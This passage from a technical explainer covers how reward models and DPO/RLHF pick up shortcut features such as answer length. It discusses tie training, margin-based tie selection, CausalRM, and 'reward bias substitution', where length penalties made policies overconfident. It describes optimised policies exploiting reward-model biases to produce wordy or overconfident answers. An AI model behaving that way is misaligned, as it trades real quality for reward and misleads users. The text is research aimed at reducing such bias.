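This is the simplest case of Moya and colleagues' general formula, which has two terms. The μ_s term, *mean bias*, arises because chosen answers are longer on average, so length predicts the choice directly. The ρ term, *correlation leakage*, arises because differences in length correlate with differences in quality. By their Theorem 4.1, if either μ_s or ρ is nonzero, the shortcut "generically" gets a nonzero weight, meaning in all but a vanishingly small share of possible cases.

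The two terms have opposite signs when both averages and ρ are positive, so they can cancel. The table applies the formula to a reward model with μ_c = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5. In the last row, the model measures quality with added noise of variance 0.25.

| Case | Average length difference μ_s | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators judge only quality | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
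| Annotators also favour length | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Chosen answers are no longer than rejected ones | 0.00 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| Annotators judge only quality, but the model reads it with noise | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

In the first row, longer answers win more often, yet length gets no weight because quality already accounts for their advantage. This is one of the theorem's exceptions, and not an unusual one. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model using core features alone, and the trained model measures those features perfectly, the correct weights also minimise the exact logistic loss. The post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, which presents the paper to a wider audience, omits this exception when it states that DPO and RLHF put weight on spurious features even with unlimited data.

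The third row shows leakage without mean bias. Longer answers tend to be better in this data but don't win more often, so length must count against an answer once quality is fixed. The model learns to penalise length, which is also a shortcut.

The model therefore keeps weight on the shortcut only if something breaks the cancellation, such as annotators who respond to length or a representation that captures quality imperfectly. Both are likely in practice. The same condition held in Colored MNIST, where colour helped predict the part of the label that shape did not explain.

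Even without such a cause, the model puts weight on the shortcut early in training. At the start, every pair has an error of one half, so the weight on length grows in proportion to μ_s, and the cancellation comes later. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, the labels depended only on core features that were correlated with the shortcuts. The shortcut weights overshot and then slowly declined over 15,000 steps, as in the earlier regression with a nearly exact copy of the concept.

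### More comparisons from the same source

The averages μ_c, μ_s and ρ are properties of the source of the comparisons. More pairs from that source give more precise estimates of these averages but do not change them, so both causes of shortcut weight remain. Moya and colleagues divide the loss of performance in deployment into two parts. The *estimation* part comes from the finite sample and shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of pairs. The *shift* part is the gap between the best model for the training source and the best model for deployment, and it stays the same however many pairs the developers collect.

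They tested this with a small neural network that scored artificial examples. When they reversed the shortcuts' correlation with quality, accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. This was partly because the core features were very noisy readings of a hidden quality, while one shortcut tracked the same quality with very little noise. The most accurate predictor on the training source therefore relied mainly on that shortcut, and more data could only bring the network closer to that predictor.

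Their experiment with a language model is harder to interpret. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, had to choose the better of two hotels for a traveller. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, including street number, building age and lobby size, had a correlation of 0.99 with overall quality in training. After DPO on 5,000 pairs, the model chose correctly in 92% of cases with the correlation intact and in 64% with it reversed. The model saw each pair only once, and at a correlation of 0.99 a shortcut's weight can take a very long time to shrink, so this failure could reflect either unfinished training or the best solution for the data.

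### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues' remedy is to add *ties*, pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in the shortcut. They choose the winner of each tie at random and leave the loss function unchanged.

To see what a tie does, suppose that the two answers differ by d in length and not at all in quality. The model's margin in favour of the longer answer is m = β·w_s·d. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up to that paper, average the loss over the two possible labels and obtain these slopes:

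slope for w_c = 0  and  slope for w_s = (β/2)·tanh(m/2)·d

The first slope is zero because every update is an error multiplied by a feature difference, and the difference in quality is zero. The second is zero only when the model scores the two answers equally. For example, if the longer answer leads by a margin of 2, the error is 0.12 when it is labelled better and 0.88 when the shorter one is. If both labels are equally likely, the larger error dominates the average update and moves the weight on length towards zero. The weight stops at zero because the two answers then have equal scores and the corrections cancel.

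Ties have no direct effect on the core weights, but the core weights readjust as the shortcut weights shrink. In the table's second row, where annotators also favour length, suppose that 30% of the training pairs are ties and that their average squared difference in length is 5. The weight on length then falls from 0.13 to 0.03, and the weight on quality rises from 0.33 to 0.38. If the model excluded length, the weight on quality would be 0.40. The general theorem also requires a stability condition, which rules out ties that reduce one shortcut's weight while increasing another's influence.

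Ties raised the neural network's accuracy when the correlations were reversed from about 25% to about 70%, once they made up a quarter of a large enough training set. For the hotels, Moya and colleagues compared ties whose options differed a lot in the seven shortcuts with ties whose options differed little. Ties made up 30% of the data in both cases. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

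| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

The last two rows used the same amount of extra data, so the contrast explains the further gain of about ten points under reversal. A model that ignored the shortcuts completely would score about the same in all three columns, so some dependence on them remains even with the better ties. In a separate series of runs, a share of just 10% ties gave an improvement of 11.4 points, about half the gain from the largest share.

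A tie adds information that ordinary comparisons lack. Someone who declares two answers equally good is saying that none of the differences between them matters, without having to list them. This is an advantage over balanced groups, which require someone to name the shortcut first. The post on tie training also contrasts ties with pairs in which the better answer is deliberately the shorter one. Such pairs reduce the weight on length faster, but this approach works only for shortcuts that someone can name, and too many of these pairs would teach the model to penalise length.

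The method depends on annotators correctly judging that two answers are equally good. If they find two answers equally convincing but miss an error in one, random labels teach the model that the error doesn't matter. Tie training would then reduce the weight on a real reason to prefer one answer, just as penalising everything outside the experts' list can remove an unknown concept. In the discussion below the post, its defenders accept that ties from careful judges can correct for what looks good at a glance, but not for what still looks good to those judges.

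### Which ties help most

A tie on which the model is already indifferent has no effect, so a developer with a limited budget should choose the ties that the model gets most wrong. The follow-up by Moya and colleagues derives, to a first approximation, each tie's effect on total reliance on the shortcuts. The exact version requires the curvature of the loss and a list of the shortcuts. A simpler rule trains a model on ordinary pairs, computes its margin m on every candidate tie and keeps the ties with the largest margins, positive or negative. If the shortcut differences follow a suitable normal distribution, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to m·tanh(m/2), which grows with the size of the margin, and no other rule that uses margins alone does better on average.

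When there are several shortcuts, correcting one tie can increase overall reliance on them even when the margin is large, because the shortcuts' weights affect one another. In 99.8% of cases in the linear experiments, the exact formula correctly predicted whether a single tie would raise or lower reliance.

Two language tests used the same small Llama model. One was a version of the hotel task. In the other, the model had to prefer the safer of two answers, and in training the safer answer usually contained more emojis. Each tie in this test paired a safe answer with a copy that had the emojis removed. With 500 ties and the correlation reversed, the model trained on randomly chosen ties picked the better hotel in 74.6% of cases, and the one trained on ties chosen by margin did so in 92.1%. In the emoji test, choosing by margin raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%. On hotels, 300 ties chosen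 by margin gave better results than 750 random ones.

These gains came from pools of ties that the experimenters made by altering the known shortcuts. Margins can rank the ties in a pool without a list of shortcuts, but they can't show whether the two answers in each pair are equally good. The results also depend heavily on the task, and in the emoji experiment accuracy stayed below 70% even with the selected ties.

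### Separating causal from non-causal features

Another approach changes the reward model and leaves the comparisons as they are. Yang and colleagues' model, CausalRM, divides the representation h into a part z_c, meant for the causes of human preference, and a part z_nc, meant for everything else, such as length. The last layer computes the reward from z_c alone. Training combines four aims:

- The reward must predict the annotators' choices.
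- A penalty limits how much information z_c carries, to discourage redundant features.
- A decoder must be able to reconstruct h from the two parts together, so that neither becomes empty of content.
- A second classifier tries to predict the choices from z_nc, and the encoder learns to make it fail.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on mathematical problems and open-ended dialogue, using models with 7 billion parameters. They report more accurate reward models, better policies after RLHF and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy than with standard reward models.

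The objective alone does not ensure that z_c excludes length. Müller and Berens trained their shortcut part on recorded values of the shortcut, whereas CausalRM receives only the comparisons. If length helps to predict the choices, the first aim favours including it in z_c, and so does the last, which removes from z_nc anything that predicts the choices. Only the limit on information works against this, and it will mainly remove features that add little once quality is known, whereas a shortcut that follows the annotators' own bias adds a lot.

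The reduced sensitivity is an experimental finding about particular data, and the names "causal" and "non-causal" describe what the two parts are meant to do. Ng and colleagues' identifiability result required a recorded shortcut or several labellers, and CausalRM has neither.

### Optimising a policy against the reward

A small weight on length has little effect when the reward model only predicts choices, but the second stage of RLHF can make it matter a great deal. That stage maximises the reward minus β times a measure of the policy's distance from the starting model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard solution:

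π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) · e^(r/β)

Length had a weight of 0.05 in the last row of the earlier table. If two equally good answers differ by one unit of length, the reward model gives the longer one a 51.2% chance of being preferred, barely above chance. But with β = 0.02, optimisation multiplies the odds of the longer answer relative to the shorter one by e^(0.05/0.02), or about 12. The factor is about 150 for a difference of two units.

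Optimisation amplifies quality by the same rule, and quality has six times the weight of length in that row. However, a model's abilities limit how much it can improve its answers, while it can almost always make them longer. Once better answers are hard to find, the remaining differences in reward come largely from length. The policy also starts to produce answers unlike the ones annotators compared, so length and quality may no longer be correlated as they were in the training data.

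DPO has no second stage, but its formula for the weights already includes the factor 1/β, so a smaller β gives the policy larger weights on both quality and length.

The evidence partly supports this account. Lamparth and colleagues describe the correlation between reward and length, and the wordy policies that result, as a recurring finding for both RLHF and DPO. But optimisation does not visibly enlarge every bias. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps against a widely available reward model, without correcting for length, the policy's expressed confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

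### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues tried to correct for length by subtracting a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens (word pieces) in an answer. They tested two penalty strengths and repeated each run with four random seeds. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. Accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with open-ended answers, but did not change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Neither problem appeared without the penalty, so the penalty must have caused them.

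Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. A calculation that is not from their paper shows how it can happen. Suppose that longer answers contain more caveats, so that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5 among the starting model's answers. Both are normally distributed with variance 1, the reward gives length a weight of 0.05 and confidence a weight of 0.03, and β is again 0.02. Optimisation then raises the average confidence by (0.03 − 0.5 × 0.05)/0.02, or 0.25 standard deviations, because the push towards longer answers offsets most of the push towards confident ones. Without the weight on length, average confidence rises by 0.03/0.02, or 1.5 standard deviations, even though its own weight in the reward is the same.

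An ordinary check of the corrected reward model would miss this. Developers usually measure how strongly the reward depends on length in a fixed set of answers, subtract that dependence, and confirm that it is gone on similar answers. In Lamparth and colleagues' linear version of this procedure, the dependence on every other listed feature stays exactly the same on that set. But optimisation changes the answers the policy writes, and the dependence can differ on the new answers.

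One paper proves that no score computed only on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful bias correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or one that went too far and lowered true quality. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set. None of the 30 published corrections the paper reviews was reported with the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart.

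Some of these corrections may have worked, but the proof means that a developer has to optimise a policy against the corrected reward and examine the policy's answers to find out. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

Tie training may be less prone to substitution, because a varied set of ties can reduce the weights on many shortcuts at once. The hotel and emoji experiments do not test this. They measure choices between two given options, whereas a shift towards overconfidence would only show up in answers the model writes itself.
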